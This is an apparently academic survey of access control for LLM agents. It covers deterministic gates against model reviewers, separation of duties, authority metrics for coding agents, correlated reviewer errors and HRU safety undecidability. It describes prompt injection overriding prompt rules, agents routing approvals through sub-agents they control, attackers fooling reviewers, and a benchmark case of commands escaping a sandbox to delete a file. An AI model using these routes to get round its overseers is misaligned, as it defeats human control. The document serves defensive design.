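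Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. It also gives designers reason to distrust shortcuts that reuse an earlier check. An overseer that looked up the merchant in the morning and reused the result in the afternoon would miss the owner's decision at noon to remove him. Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. They also noted that it is hard to prove that a system prevents all unauthorised use, because the proof would have to cover every possible threat.

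### Enforcement outside the language model

Writing rules in an agent's prompt is the easiest way to give it rules, but this cannot make the model a reference monitor. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains that untrusted text in the same input can override them. The check has to be outside the model and cover every path to an effect. Even then, if the checker is a second model, it still reads text that the agent controls.

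Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that training alone cannot guarantee that a model will never treat an attacker's text as a command. Even the markers that label a passage as an instruction are ordinary tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, so an attacker can imitate them and the model has no unforgeable record of where a passage came from. Bhattarai and Vu conclude that a second model screening the same text has the same limitation.

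They propose a gate that contains no language model. The agent's model may only propose actions from a finite set $\mathcal{A}$, and the gate applies a fixed function

$$\sigma(a, p, c) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{deny}\}$$

to the action $a$, its parameters $p$ and the context $c$, which includes the user's identity and labels recording where the data came from. The function is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same answer. If the gate checks every action and implements $\sigma$ correctly, no output of the model can cause a denied action to run. This theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions. Its use is to show what a designer has to get right, namely the gate, the code that turns approved actions into tool calls, and the labels, all of which belong to the trusted computing base.

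Bhattarai and Vu argue against learned defences with a proof sketch that asserts, but does not derive, that an attacker can always find text that crosses a learned boundary. Even if that is right, it shows only that some attack succeeds with a probability above zero. That rules out a guarantee, but a very small probability might be acceptable for statements to suppliers, though not for payments. They also limit their claim to authorisation. A gate can stop an agent from sending mail to a stranger, but it cannot stop harmful content in a message the agent is allowed to send. They set targets for their design, such as wrongly blocking fewer than 5% of legitimate actions, but give no measurements.

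Most research defences put a deterministic policy outside the model, according to *ConfGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance. One of its examples is CaMeL, which builds a plan from the user's trusted request alone and runs it in a restricted interpreter. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test of agents exposed to prompt injection.

The finite set of actions fits the mail module well but the coder badly, because "run this program" is a single action whose effects depend on the program. *Tether* (2026) makes the same point about agents that work through a command line, where it is often unclear from a command's text what the command will touch. It uses one component to work out a command's effects and another, with a machine-checked proof, to apply the policy. The proof does not help if the first component gets the effects wrong.

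### What fixed rules miss

The argument for model-based reviewers is that some requests satisfy every rule and are still wrong. Kaul and colleagues give the example of an agent that may issue refunds up to a certain amount. A refund under the limit may still need a manager's consent, or the firm may have temporarily suspended refunds. *Kairos* (2026) argues more generally that nobody can specify a principal's intentions completely in advance, so a monitor that can only answer yes or no has to err towards refusing legitimate work or letting attacks through.

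A fixed rule can also be wrong, and it then gives the same wrong result each time the same case comes up. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which applies written logical rules to agents' tool calls, warns that a deterministic policy is not necessarily correct or complete.

*AgentTrust* (2026) compared fixed rules with language models on a test set made up mainly of attacks that depend on intent rather than on recognisable wording. The rules classified 48.1% of the cases correctly. Four language models from two providers scored between 83.6% and 85.2% and blocked almost no harmless actions. On a separate set of 630 actions, where the rules were already strong, the rules missed 6.1% of the harmful ones. Adding a model that intervened only when confident cut this to 0.9%, while the false alarm rate stayed at 2.1%. These figures come from the system's own developers, but they fit the argument in *Kairos*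 about where fixed rules should fail.

Anthropic has gone furthest in relying on a model's judgement. In August 2026 it made auto mode, in which a classifier reviews most actions, the default in Claude Code for several subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports research suggesting that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions than manual approval. The research used sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, and a model graded the severity of the harm. It also does not show how the classifier would compare with a fixed gate.

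Model reviewers also tend to miss more harmful actions when they wrongly flag fewer safe ones. Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. According to company figures reported by gu-log (2026), the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, while the two stages together wrongly flagged 0.4%. But on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the share that got through rose from 1.8% with the first stage alone to 5.7% with both.

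With more data, the gate can settle some apparent questions of meaning by checking facts. *ConfGuard* refuses a maintenance action if its values are physically inconsistent with a calibrated model of the machine. The office overseer could similarly compare the total on each statement with the accounts file. Such checks would still miss some problems, since a message can contain correct figures and still insult the customer.

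A designer can use both kinds of check, but the way they combine matters. Let $A_D$ be the set of requests that the fixed rules would allow and $A_M$ the set that the model reviewer would allow. If a request needs both approvals, the system allows

$$A_D \cap A_M \subseteq A_D.$$

If an action needs approval from both the fixed rules and the model reviewer, an attacker who misleads the reviewer still can't get the system to allow anything the rules forbid. If either approval were enough, the system would allow every action approved by the rules or the reviewer, $A_D \cup A_M$, and a misled reviewer could widen the agent's authority. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends requiring both approvals, with deterministic checks in control and the model as a bounded adviser. Kaul and colleagues likewise apply the most restrictive verdict. Requiring both approvals leads to more refusals,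 and an attacker who can influence the reviewer can use it to block legitimate work.

Under the formula, only the reviewer also checks actions inside $A_D$. If the rules allow nearly anything, as they may for a coder, the reviewer is the only effective check.

### An experiment with four roles

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested prompts, fixed rules and a sandbox against overlapping sets of attacks. Jing's system has four roles. A planner drafts actions, and a policy gate answers each with "allow", "ask" (a human must approve) or "deny". An executor performs only the actions that pass, after rechecking their approvals, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The gate contains no language model. The implementation has 1,635 lines of Python and a policy of 17 rules, a tiny fraction of the size of GCOS III, though its security also depends on Python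 and Windows.

The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous operation, 31 attacks on the approval process, and 32 deliberate faults such as a missing policy file. Jing fixed the benchmark before evaluating any of the eight versions of the system. The simplest version executed everything, and the last combined all the checks with an operating-system sandbox.

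For comparison, Jing gave three language models (Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra) a prompt that told them to require approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged 150 of the cases five times. They let the dangerous operation through in 349 of 447 usable answers (78.1%). The five answers to the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, even at the setting that should minimise random variation.

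The 78.1% partly results from the choice to count "ask" as permission in Jing's headline figures, on the assumption that an agent working alone would grant its own request. A model that asked for confirmation, as the prompt told it to, therefore counts as having let the operation through. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, but it asked for confirmation in 32.7% of its answers across all cases. An attentive human could have stopped some of those operations. The gate's results are counted the same way, so the choice does not by itself favour the gate.

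The main comparison uses the 117 disguised attacks that could actually run:

| Version | Attacks that succeeded, of 117 | Ordinary tasks refused, of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution, no checks | 115 (98.3%) | 0 |
| Gate that matches the text of commands | 51 (43.6%) | 0 |
| Full system without the sandbox | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| Full system with the sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 6 (11.1%) |

Between the first row and the last, successful attacks fell by 106. The text-matching gate accounts for 64 of that drop, the rest of the four-role design for 15, and the sandbox for 27. Although the gate was fully deterministic, it still let through more than two-fifths of the attacks, because the same operation can take many forms on a command line. The sandbox stopped most of the remaining attacks by blocking the commands' effects, without interpreting them. The final version did less well on openly dangerous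 operations, with a false-allow rate of 23.0%, again with "ask" counted as permission.

Jing worked out the last row from a model of the sandbox's behaviour and then reran 94 of the attacks in the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable test, 5 (7.6%) succeeded. This is close to the model's 7.7%, but the model had predicted none of those five successes, so the match is less reassuring than it looks. One of the five was a real escape, in which a command deleted a file outside the working folder, on another disk volume, without any error message. A separate comparison of 88 attacks with the sandbox on and off gives better evidence that the sandbox contributes a great deal, since it stopped 45 attacks that otherwise ran.

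All six wrongly refused tasks involved the sandbox, and the gate refused none of them. Jing traces the refusals to a temporary folder that was on the gate's list of permitted places but outside the area where the sandbox allowed writing. With only 54 ordinary tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate runs from about 5% to 22%. The prompted models did better, though on a smaller sample. Claude Opus 5 failed to carry out 1 of 30 ordinary tasks, and the other two carried out all of theirs.

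### Defects that only testing found

The benchmark exposed four defects in Jing's implementation that design review had missed. Two concerned approvals. At first, an approval covered the description of an action but not the file that would run, so an agent could change the file after approval. In real runs, two of seven such changes deleted a decoy file. Jing then had both the gate and the executor compute a digest of the file, as in the office example, and none of the seven ran. The system blocked 90.3% of attacks on the approval process, up from 61.3%.

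The other approval defect let an agent reuse an approval. The system blocked 77.8% of these replays before Jing made approvals single-use, and all of them afterwards. Neither repair helps when an approval goes stale because circumstances change while the file stays the same.

A third defect was an undefined variable that made part of the gate fail on every request it handled. The gate turned each failure into a refusal, as fail-safe defaults require, so the bug looked like strictness. Saltzer and Schroeder expected mistaken refusals to be noticed quickly, but that depends on someone wanting the refused action, and in a benchmark made up mostly of attacks, a refusal usually counts as a success. The default also did not always work, since the system refused as it should only 87.5% of the time in the fault tests.

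The last defect was that the log lost records when several processes wrote to it at once. It lost 9.66% with two writers and 31.32% with eight. Locking the file stopped the losses but made each write about four and a half times slower. The log had passed every test in which one process wrote at a time, so an owner who relied on it would have had no sign that entries were missing.

Jing, an independent researcher, is the paper's only author. All the tests ran on a single Windows computer, and nobody else has repeated them yet. The experiment assumes that the agent cannot modify the gate, the policy or the log, so it measures how well a protected gate judges requests but gives little evidence of how hard the protection is to break. However, during a first run with the sandbox switched off, two test commands accidentally reached the live installation through a network path and deleted a protected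 file. A monitoring check detected the change, and Jing restored the file and repeated the run without commands of that kind. The accident showed that the sandbox had been helping to keep the agent away from the gate's own files, as well as stopping other attacks.

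## Separation of duties: no single module both proposes and approves

A reference monitor can enforce a policy perfectly even if the policy gives one module too much authority. If the same module may draft a payment and approve it, the monitor will let a bad payment through, because the module has permission for every step. Separation of duties, which accountants used long before computers, addresses this problem by splitting a sensitive act into steps and giving the steps to different people.

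Simon and Zurko (1997) illustrate separation of duties with purchase orders in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*. An employee who both creates and approves orders can approve a fake one and keep the money. If two people have to take part, fraud requires a conspiracy, and either conspirator may give the other away. The second person may also catch an honest mistake. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) list a similar design principle, which they credit to R. Needham. If a lock needs two keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it.

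Deception is a particular worry for agents. An instruction planted in an invoice may take over the planner, but under separation of duties the attacker also has to deceive whoever approves the planner's requests. Jing's system assigns planning, approval, execution and audit to four separate parts.

### Certified procedures

In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), Clark and Wilson built separation of duties into a general model of computer security. The military systems Anderson studied had to keep secrets from people without clearance. Businesses care more about keeping accurate accounts, so Clark and Wilson's model concerns who may change data and how.

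Constrained data is the model's term for data whose correctness matters, such as account balances. Users can change it only by running a transformation procedure, a program that someone has certified to take the data from one valid state to another. For example, a procedure for paying a supplier reduces the bank balance and the amount owed by the same sum, so the books still balance. The system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data, and every procedure logs enough for someone to reconstruct what it did.

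Information from outside, such as an invoice, can contain anything. A procedure that takes it as input must always either turn it into valid data or reject it. This is hard to guarantee when the procedure includes a language model, since nobody can check how the model will respond to every possible invoice.

Clark and Wilson divided work into steps for different people, and they also barred anyone who can certify a procedure from executing it. Otherwise a clerk could certify a payment procedure that sends money to himself, and then run it.

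Clark and Wilson's rule that nobody who certifies a procedure may execute it also means that nobody who executes it may certify it. In this form, the rule is the closest classical version of the principle that neither an overseer nor the modules it regulates can alter the overseer. In the office agent, the policy and the overseer's program correspond to the certified procedure. The planner, the coder and the mail module act under the policy, and the overseer runs it, so none of them may certify changes to it. Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamperproof keeps out unauthorised changes, while Clark and Wilson's rule also limits who can be authorised to make changes.

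The rule is stricter than the principle because it also stops the certifier from using what she certified. The office owner writes the policy and gives the agent its tasks, so she would have to hand one of those jobs to a colleague. Small firms often cannot manage this. Simon and Zurko describe a commercial security device whose documentation suggested that a small company could let one person both choose the authorising officers and act as one.

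They also point out that the model did not record who had certified a procedure, so a security administrator had to remember the names and enforce the rule by hand. An agent's log of policy changes therefore needs to identify who approved each change, so that the system can check whether that person was allowed to approve it.

### Static and dynamic separation

Under static separation, someone who can hold one role can never hold the other. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, defines a static policy by the minimum number of users who must cooperate to have all the permissions a sensitive task requires. Static separation is easy to enforce because the system only checks it when someone assigns the roles. Simon and Zurko consider it too rigid for real organisations, where people often have good reasons to act in both roles.

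Dynamic separation depends on what a person has already done. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, gives the example of paying by cheque, where a clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a different clerk issues the cheque. A clerk may prepare one voucher and issue the cheque for another, but may not do both for the same voucher. A supervisor can stand in for an absent clerk, but cannot then approve a voucher he prepared.

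Sandhu had proposed a way to enforce this in *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties* (1988). Each voucher carries a list of the remaining steps and the role each step requires. When someone completes a step, the system replaces the role with that person's name. If Tom tries to issue a cheque for a voucher he prepared, the system finds his name on it and refuses.

This does not work for an account, which may receive hundreds of entries in a firm with a few dozen clerks. Sandhu therefore lets people change accounts only by processing vouchers, and enforces separation on the vouchers. The account itself records only a few names, such as that of the supervisor who opened it, who may not also close it.

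Simon and Zurko sorted the variants that earlier authors had proposed and added history-based separation:

| Variant | What one person may do |
|---|---|
| Static | Hold only one of the two roles, ever |
| Simple dynamic | Hold both roles, but not act in both at the same time |
| Object-based | Act in both roles, but never twice on the same object |
| Operational | Hold both roles, if together they do not cover every step of a task |
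| History-based | Hold every permission for a task, but not perform every step on the same object |

Simple dynamic separation is weak by itself because one person could prepare a voucher as a clerk, then switch roles and approve it as a supervisor.

An agent can use both static and dynamic separation. Static separation suits the overseer and the planner, because the overseer should never propose actions and the planner should never approve them. If the office had several coders, they could review each other's programs under a dynamic rule that no coder reviews its own. That rule needs a complete record of who wrote what. Jing's log could not have supported it while it was losing entries, because a missing entry might have shown that the reviewer was also the author.

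Sandhu also considered programs that make the approval decision. He wanted separate programs to prepare, approve and issue, with a rule that the same programmer could not modify all three. He rejected the argument that a single program could do all three steps as long as its programmer did not use it in production. Automation thus moves the separation from the people who carry out the steps to the people who can change the programs. By the same reasoning, a planner and an overseer are not separate if one coder module can rewrite both, even if they run as different processes.

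The rule is still standard practice. NIST, the US standards institute, includes it as control AC-5 in Revision 5 of its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. An organisation has to identify and document the duties that need separating, and define access permissions that support the separation. The accompanying discussion, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, adds that staff who administer access control should not also administer audit. The office partly follows this, since the owner can change the policy but can only read the log. AC-5 lets each organisation choose which duties to separate, and includes no way to measure how much separation a system achieves.

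### Measuring who has to take part

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Huihao Jing and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a measure for agents. (Huihao Jing is not the Jing who tested the four-role system.) It examines which groups of principals can bring about a given result, whatever the modes and roles are called.

The method starts with a portfolio $\mathcal{X}^*$, a fixed list of outcomes that matter, such as reading a file of passwords or deleting a file outside the working folder. A group of principals is sufficient for an outcome $x$ if the system's rules let the group bring about $x$ on its own. It is a minimal sufficient coalition if removing any member would make it insufficient.

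Take three banks and one outcome, that a client receives compensation. In bank A, the case handler has no access to payments, so no group can bring it about. In bank B, the case handler (CH) can pay directly. In bank C, the case handler can only request a payment, and a payment reviewer (PR) has to approve it. The minimal sufficient coalitions are

$$\mathcal{M}_A(x) = \varnothing, \qquad \mathcal{M}_B(x) = \{\{CH\}\}, \qquad \mathcal{M}_C(x) = \{\{CH, PR\}\}.$$

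A real agent can be in many states $q$ under the same settings $C$, because it starts and stops sub-agents as it works. Chen and colleagues collect the minimal coalitions from every state the settings permit:

$$\mathcal{H}_C(x) = \bigcup_{q} \mathcal{M}_q(x).$$

System Authority, $v_C$, is the share of the portfolio that at least one coalition can bring about. Let $\mathcal{X}_C$ be the set of those outcomes, and for each of them let $m_C(x)$ be the size of the smallest coalition. Authority Separation, $\bar m_C$, is the average of these sizes:

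$$v_C = \frac{|\mathcal{X}_C|}{|\mathcal{X}^*|}, \qquad m_C(x) = \min_{S \in \mathcal{H}_C(x)} |S|, \qquad \bar m_C = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}_C|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}_C} m_C(x).$$

With compensation as the only outcome in the portfolio, bank A has $v = 0$ and no value for $\bar m$, bank B has $v = 1$ and $\bar m = 1$, and bank C has $v = 1$ and $\bar m = 2$. Bank B can do more than bank A, while bank C can do the same as bank B but requires a second person. Because the measure uses the smallest coalition in any state, an outcome that usually needs two principals counts as needing one if a single principal can achieve it in some permitted state. This is sensible for security, since an attacker may be able to wait for that state.

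Principal Authority measures how much one principal $p$ can bring about. Let $d_C(p,x)$ be the size of the smallest minimal coalition for $x$ that includes $p$. The score of $p$ for that outcome is $s(p,x) = 1/d_C(p,x)$, or 0 if no minimal coalition includes $p$. Principal Authority is the average score over the whole portfolio:

$$a_C(p) = \frac{\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}^*} s(p,x)}{|\mathcal{X}^*|}.$$

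A principal scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner and 1/3 if it needs two. It gets no credit for joining a group that could bring about the outcome without it. The case handler scores 1 in bank B and 1/2 in bank C, where the payment reviewer also scores 1/2.

### Three coding agents

Chen and colleagues applied the measures to 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode. Their portfolio of 599 outcomes covered files, networks, passwords, databases, software releases and business records. Each outcome had a definition of success. For example, replacing a password counted only if the new one worked and the old one no longer did. The researchers inspected each product's source code and ran the operations in controlled environments. They supplied the reviewers' decisions themselves, so the results show what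 an approval makes possible, not how often a reviewer would approve.

| Configuration | Possible outcomes, of 599 | Possible for one principal alone | Authority Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask or Auto | 597 | 318 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 537 | 1.000 |
| Gemini, Default | 552 | 79 | 1.857 |
| Gemini, Default with model review | 552 | 11 | 2.837 |
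| Gemini, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 1.013 |
| Gemini, Yolo with model review | 552 | 11 | 1.993 |
| Gemini, Plan | 76 | 69 | 1.092 |

Codex asks the user for approval in Ask mode and asks a model, the Guardian, in Auto mode. In both modes the assistant can bring about 318 outcomes alone and another 279 with a reviewer, while two are impossible. Its Principal Authority is therefore

$$\frac{318 + 279/2}{599} \approx 0.764.$$

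Despite its name, Full Access mode adds only two outcomes to those the agent can bring about, but it raises the share the assistant can bring about alone from 53% to 100%. An owner who chose the mode for convenience would remove the need for a second principal on 279 outcomes.

OpenCode's Plan mode stops the main agent from using the ordinary file-editing tool. But Plan and Build modes allow exactly the same 537 outcomes, all of which a single principal can produce, because Plan restricts a tool and the agent can still get the same results without it. Gemini's Plan mode removes the command-line tool, which cuts the possible outcomes from 552 to 76.

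Gemini's optional model reviewer, Conseca, leaves the number of possible outcomes unchanged in every mode. It adds one required participant to all but 11 of the 552 outcomes in Default and Yolo, and those 11 finish before the review. Authority Separation therefore rises by 0.98 participants.

Codex's Guardian is less purely a reviewer because it can cause about 134 outcomes without the assistant. Of these, 104 only involve reading information, which a reviewer may need to do, but most of the others change something, such as the state of a terminal. The Guardian's Principal Authority in Auto mode is $(134 + 279/2)/599 \approx 0.457$, while the user in Ask mode, who only approves, has 0.233. An owner who wants an approver that cannot act would have to remove the Guardian's power to cause outcomes on its own.

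These figures apply to particular versions of the products and weight every outcome equally, so deleting a customer database counts the same as reading a minor file. A different portfolio would give different averages. The researchers may also have missed some ways to reach an outcome, in which case the true System Authority is higher than they report, or the number of required participants is lower.

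### Copied and divided authority

People often add agents to a system so that they can check each other, but an extra agent may only be another holder of the same authority. Consider one outcome, such as publishing a program:

| Design | Minimal coalitions | Scores | Principals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coder | {coder} | coder 1 | 1 |
| Two coders with the same permissions | {coder 1}, {coder 2} | 1 each | 1 |
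| One coder and a required reviewer | {coder, reviewer} | 1/2 each | 2 |

Chen and colleagues call the two-coder design "authority replication" and the design with a required reviewer "authority separation." Both designs have two agents, but only the second prevents an agent from publishing alone. Optional review would not prevent this, because the coder could still publish without it.

In the products studied, assistants often copy their permissions to the assistants they start. When Codex's main assistant starts another, the new one inherits its permissions and has the same Principal Authority, 0.764 in Ask and Auto modes. Starting more assistants doesn't change the first one's score. In OpenCode, a sub-agent named Explore, whose job is to look through code, can bring about all 537 outcomes by itself. Gemini's sub-agents vary more. In modes with a command line, its Generalist has the same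 authority as the main assistant, while its Investigator scores at most 0.115 and its help agent scores zero.

Dividing authority lowers the original holder's Principal Authority score. In Gemini's Yolo mode, which asks the user to confirm almost nothing, the assistant scores 0.916. With model review switched on, the assistant's score falls to 0.468 and the reviewer's is 0.450.

As an invented example, suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of taking over any one agent, independently of the others. If five agents can each publish alone, the chance that the attacker controls at least one of them is $1 - 0.98^5 \approx 9.6\%$. If publishing requires both a coder and a reviewer, the chance of controlling both is $0.02^2 = 0.04\%$. An extra agent can therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on whether it can publish alone or must act jointly with another agent. The 0.04% depends heavily on the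 assumption of independence.

### Agents that approve each other

Even requiring a second principal may not produce a separate decision. According to an industry analysis that Jing quotes, separation of duties works because people cannot approve their own requests, whereas agents can, "by routing through each other".

Suppose the policy requires a different principal to approve any payment the planner proposes. If the planner can start a sub-agent that inherits the right to approve, it can also write the sub-agent's instructions and choose the documents it reads. When the sub-agent approves the payment, the log contains two identifiers and the written rule has been met, but the planner controlled all the inputs to both decisions. Two permanent modules that approve each other's requests have the same weakness if either can instruct the other.

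A manager can order an employee to sign a form, but the employee may refuse, report the manager or worry about going to prison. This risk of exposure is why separation discourages fraud among people. A sub-agent has no job to lose and may have no information except what the planner gave it. So the main benefit of separating modules is that another principal judges the request on different grounds, and that benefit disappears if the proposer controls the judge.

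Simon and Zurko offer a partial remedy. They argue that a system has to separate duties between users, not just between principals, because one user may act through several principals. The system should therefore be able to group all of a user's principals. Similarly, an overseer can treat a module and every sub-agent it starts as one party when counting approvals.

The proposer should not choose its approver either. Clark and Wilson suggested picking the people for an operation at random, so that conspirators could not count on being picked together. Nash and Poland studied a device that protected financial transactions using two separate groups of officers. One or two people from each group served each day, and every transaction needed an officer from each group. In the office agent, the owner could set up the reviewer, write its instructions and decide which records it reads, so that the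 planner supplies only the request.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

Two reviewers that neither control each other nor share a creator may still miss the same bad requests. Suppose each misses a fraction $q$ of them. Let $X$ be 1 when the first reviewer misses a request and 0 otherwise, and define $Y$ in the same way for the second. Each variable has mean $q$ and variance $q(1-q)$. If their correlation is $\rho$, their covariance is $\rho q(1-q)$, so the probability that both miss the request is

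$$P(X = 1, Y = 1) = E[XY] = q^2 + \rho\, q(1-q).$$

If two reviewers each miss 10% and their errors are independent, both miss $0.1^2 = 1\%$. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss $0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 5.5\%$. The second reviewer then catches 45% of the first reviewer's misses, compared with 90% under independence.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate among nine language models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong when it differed from the majority view of 100 people. Across 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, and individual pairs ranged from 0.161 to 0.603. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one.

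Kohli converts the average correlation $\bar\phi$ into a number of effectively independent votes. For $k$ judges,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18.$$

However many judges with this average correlation someone adds, the number cannot exceed $1/0.391 \approx 2.6$.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern in a different task, judging which of two answers is better. Ten models provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones. Errors had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their random training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using different models therefore seems to help but does not make the reviewers independent.

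Putting these correlations into the formula gives a rough idea of their importance for approvals:

| Correlation between reviewers' errors | Bad requests both miss, if each misses 10% |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (average between different models) | 3.2% |
| 0.39 (average among Kohli's nine judges) | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 10% |

The correlations come from tests of language and preference, so they may not carry over to judging payments or programs. Kohli's models also predate the current generation, and people disagreed a lot on a third of the test items. The correlations could be higher under deliberate attack, because an attacker can search for wording that misleads several models at once.

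Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures count every reviewer as a separate principal, regardless of independence or diligence. A user who approves every prompt without reading it still raises Authority Separation from one to two, even though that user catches no bad requests that the other reviewer misses.

A second reviewer also refuses some legitimate requests. If two independent reviewers each wrongly refuse 5% of legitimate requests and both must approve, together they refuse 9.75%. With a correlation of 0.5 between their wrong refusals, the figure falls to about 7.4%. Similar reviewers therefore wrongly refuse fewer requests but also provide less protection, so few extra refusals don't show that the second reviewer is working well.

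An owner can make the reviewers' errors less alike by giving each reviewer different evidence as well as a different model. A forged letterhead might mislead a language model that reads the message, but it would not affect a fixed program that only checks the total against the accounts file.

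## Passing authority between modules without letting it grow

A rule that the planner proposes payments and a reviewer approves them works only while the planner cannot obtain the reviewer's permissions. Modules have ordinary reasons to pass permissions to each other. A planner that starts a sub-agent to sort invoices has to give it access to the invoice folder, and a coder may need a password for an hour. Each transfer may look harmless, but several in a row can leave a module with a permission nobody meant it to have. An owner who lets modules pass on permissions therefore needs to know which permissions each module could end up with.

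### The access matrix and its commands

Anderson's matrix of permissions records who may do what at one moment. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes how such a matrix changes. In both matrices, each cell contains a subject's rights over an object. The 1976 matrix changes only through a fixed set of commands. A command tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells and, if they all are, carries out a fixed series of operations. Each operation enters or deletes a right in a cell, or creates or destroys a subject or an object.

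One of their examples is the common arrangement in which whoever creates a file owns it and can give others access. Write $P[x,f]$ for the rights that subject $x$ has over file $f$. The command by which $x$ gives $y$ write access is

$$\text{if } \mathit{own} \in P[x,f], \text{ then enter } \mathit{write} \text{ into } P[y,f].$$

Nothing requires $x$ and $y$ to be different, so a file's owner can give itself write access.

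Suppose someone installed the office agent while logged in under the overseer's account. The operating system then recorded the overseer, rather than the firm's owner, as the owner of the policy file, although the installer gave it only read access:

| | Policy file | Accounts | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | none | none | none |
| Coder | none | read | none |
| Mail module | none | none | none |
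| Overseer | own, read | none | add lines |

The overseer can gain write access to the policy file even though no cell in the policy column contains "write". If it runs the command with itself as both $x$ and $y$, its cell becomes "own, read, write", and it can add any supplier to the list. Another command would give the planner write access too. To prevent this, the firm's owner has to own the file herself, so that no module has "own" in that column.

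She has no row in the table because she could always give a module write access, so including her would make the answer trivial. Harrison and colleagues recommend removing such trusted subjects before asking what the others could do.

### Can a program predict the outcome?

Harrison and colleagues say a right leaks when a command enters it into a cell that did not contain it. A leak is not necessarily bad, since any system that allows sharing has to let some rights spread. The safety question is whether any sequence of the given commands, starting from a given matrix, can leak a given right. If so, the matrix is unsafe for that right.

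No program can answer the question for every matrix and every set of commands. Harrison and colleagues proved this by showing how an access matrix can imitate any Turing machine, a simplified model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape and changes its internal state according to fixed rules. Each subject represents one square of the tape and owns the subject for the next square. A right that the subject has over itself records the symbol on its square, and another right marks the machine's position and state. Each rule of the machine becomes one or two commands. The right that represents the machine's final state then leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. A program that could answer every safety question could therefore predict whether any Turing machine will reach its final state, which no program can do.

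Writing a separate checking program for each system also fails in general. Harrison and colleagues found that for some fixed sets of commands, no program gives the right answer for every starting matrix.

Restricting the commands can make the question answerable. The lecture slides in Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* add two results from later work by Harrison and Ruzzo on systems that never remove anything:

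| Restriction | Can a program always decide safety? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Commands only add, and test up to two conditions each | No |
| Commands only add, and test at most one condition each | Yes |
| Commands cannot create subjects or objects | Yes, but probably too slowly for large systems |
| Each command performs only one operation | Yes |

Banning the removal of rights is therefore not enough to make a system predictable. The restriction to one operation is enough, but it is hard to use in practice because even creating a file takes two operations, one to create it and one to record its owner.

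### A mistake in the proof

The proof for one-operation commands limits the length of the shortest leak, so a program could try every sequence of commands up to that length. Harrison and colleagues ignored all commands that delete rights. They reasoned that commands can test only whether a right is present, so deleting one never helps to satisfy a test.

Thirty years later, Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found a counterexample. Take one subject that already has a right over itself, one command that deletes the right and one that enters it. Deleting the right and entering it again is a leak under the 1976 definition, because the cell was empty just before the last step. Without the deletion, there is no leak. Tripunitara and Li corrected the proof by allowing for such deletions, and the result survived with a longer limit. For $g$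 rights, $s$ subjects and $o$ objects (with subjects counted among the objects), the limit rises from

$$g(s+1)(o+1)+1 \quad\text{to at most}\quad g(s+1)(o+2)+4+g(2s+o+2).$$

The office table has four rights, four subjects and seven objects. If its commands performed one operation each, the limit would rise from 161 commands to 252.

The correction also raised doubts about the definition. The owner has little reason to worry if the coder loses its access to the accounts and later regains it. Tripunitara and Li argue that she should instead ask whether a right can appear in a cell that lacked it at the start. Under that definition, the original proof for one-operation commands is correct, and the general question is still undecidable.

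### Turning the question into a lookup

Even with the undecidability result, a particular system may be safe, and it may be possible to prove that it is. Harrison and colleagues compare this to grammars. No program can tell for every grammar of a certain kind whether it is ambiguous, but people have proved that the grammars of particular programming languages are unambiguous. A designer who wants a safety proof has to choose a system simple enough to have one.

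The simplest choice is to give the modules no command that adds rights to the access matrix, so the matrix stays the same while the agent runs. The owner can then find out whether the overseer could ever write to its policy file by looking at one cell and checking that only she can change the matrix. Separation is useful even if the overseer would never misuse the power to change its own rights, because withholding that power lets the owner predict what the overseer will be permitted to do.

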